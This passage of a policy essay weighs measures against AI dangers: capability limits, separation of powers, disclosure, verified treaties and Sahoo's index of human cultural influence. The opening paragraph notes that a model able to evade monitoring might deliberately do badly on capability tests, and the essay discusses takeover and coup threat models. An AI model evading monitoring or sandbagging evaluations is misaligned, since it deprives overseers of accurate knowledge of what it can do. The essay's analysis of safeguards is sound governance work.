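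Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors based at the companies would check the results. This seems better than relying on loss alone, though a model that is good at evading monitoring might also deliberately do badly on capability tests.

### Which dangers would limits address?

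Limits of this kind would help most against a sudden takeover, as long as they covered models that companies keep for internal use. They might also stop one company from getting far ahead of the rest, which would make a coup harder. If China joined and both countries could check each other's compliance, they would have less reason to bomb each other's data centres out of fear.

Limits on AI capabilities would do much less to prevent gradual disempowerment. Employers could replace people with AI that is only about as good, as long as it is cheaper. A dictator might accept the limits too. Finnveden and colleagues think a lasting regime could rely on human-level systems and ban anything better. An officer could still trust a false warning from today's AI, and fairly ordinary robots could build enough factories to ruin the environment. Limits would give people more time to deal with these problems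 but wouldn't solve them.

The limits might also concentrate power. If a few companies decided what everyone was allowed to build, and only they could afford to demonstrate adequate safeguards, they would face fewer competitors. Altman and Brockman themselves value competition partly because it helps prevent concentrated power. A public body could set the limits instead, but its members would need to be independent of both the companies and the head of government.

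### Measures that help against several dangers

Separation of powers means no single person can control the most capable AI systems or change their goals. One body might set the rules, another operate the systems and a third inspect them. This would make a coup harder, give citizens more places to challenge a bad decision, and reduce the chance that one mistaken leader starts a war.

The best evidence for requiring people to act together comes from other fields. American nuclear missile crews must act together to launch, and nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile without authorization. But the rule restrains only the crews, because the president can order a launch alone. If AI replaced the crews, its designers would have to build in a similar check.

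In September, six American companies signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that these include independent audits and that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The audits could be a useful start, but the board would be a weak check on a president who could replace any members who disagreed with him.

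Public information about the strongest systems would help legislators, rival companies and foreign governments notice danger in time to respond. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data.

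Publishing information can encourage others to do the same. Kaplan released Anthropic's loss figures less than two weeks after Pachocki released OpenAI's. Nobody has shown that this made AI safer, but disclosure has worked elsewhere. After the US government began publishing factories' toxic emissions in the late 1980s, the emissions that companies reported fell by almost half in about a decade, though changes in measurement may explain part of the fall. Disclosure also has risks. Pachocki acknowledges that his figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, and a country that learned it was far behind might race harder.

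International limits could slow a race and make war less likely, but only if countries can check that others are obeying. Under a 1987 treaty with on-site inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in four years. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The comparison is imperfect because missiles are easier to count than germs, and AI software is easier to hide than either. The missile treaty also collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of cheating.

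Still, inspectors could check data centres without monitoring everyone's private life. An inspectorate that could report violations but had no police or army would be far less useful to a tyrant than Bostrom's cameras. It would also be less effective, because governments would have to enforce its findings themselves.

Measuring human influence could reveal a gradual loss of control and might also expose a leader who was quietly removing other people from decisions. Sahoo's cultural index, one of the more detailed proposals, is a weighted average of four scores. Suppose the weights are equal, the human shares of cultural production, selection and conversation score 60, 30 and 80, and the diversity of AI-made culture scores 70. The index is then 60. If the selection score fell from 30 to 10 while diversity rose from 70 to 90, the index would still be 60, even though people had lost most of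 their say over what others see.

Sahoo would also, sensibly, require a review if any single score fell too far within a year, and the companies responsible would have to justify themselves. Citizens chosen partly by lot would set binding standards, and companies would need permission before releasing new kinds of cultural AI. Ireland has used a citizens' assembly successfully. The assembly's recommendations on abortion led to a referendum in 2018, which passed by about two to one. But that assembly only gave advice, and the public had the final say. An assembly with binding power over culture could protect people from manipulation by AI, or it could become a censor. Nobody has tried Sahoo's scheme, so we don't know how early its warnings would come or whether anyone would act on them.
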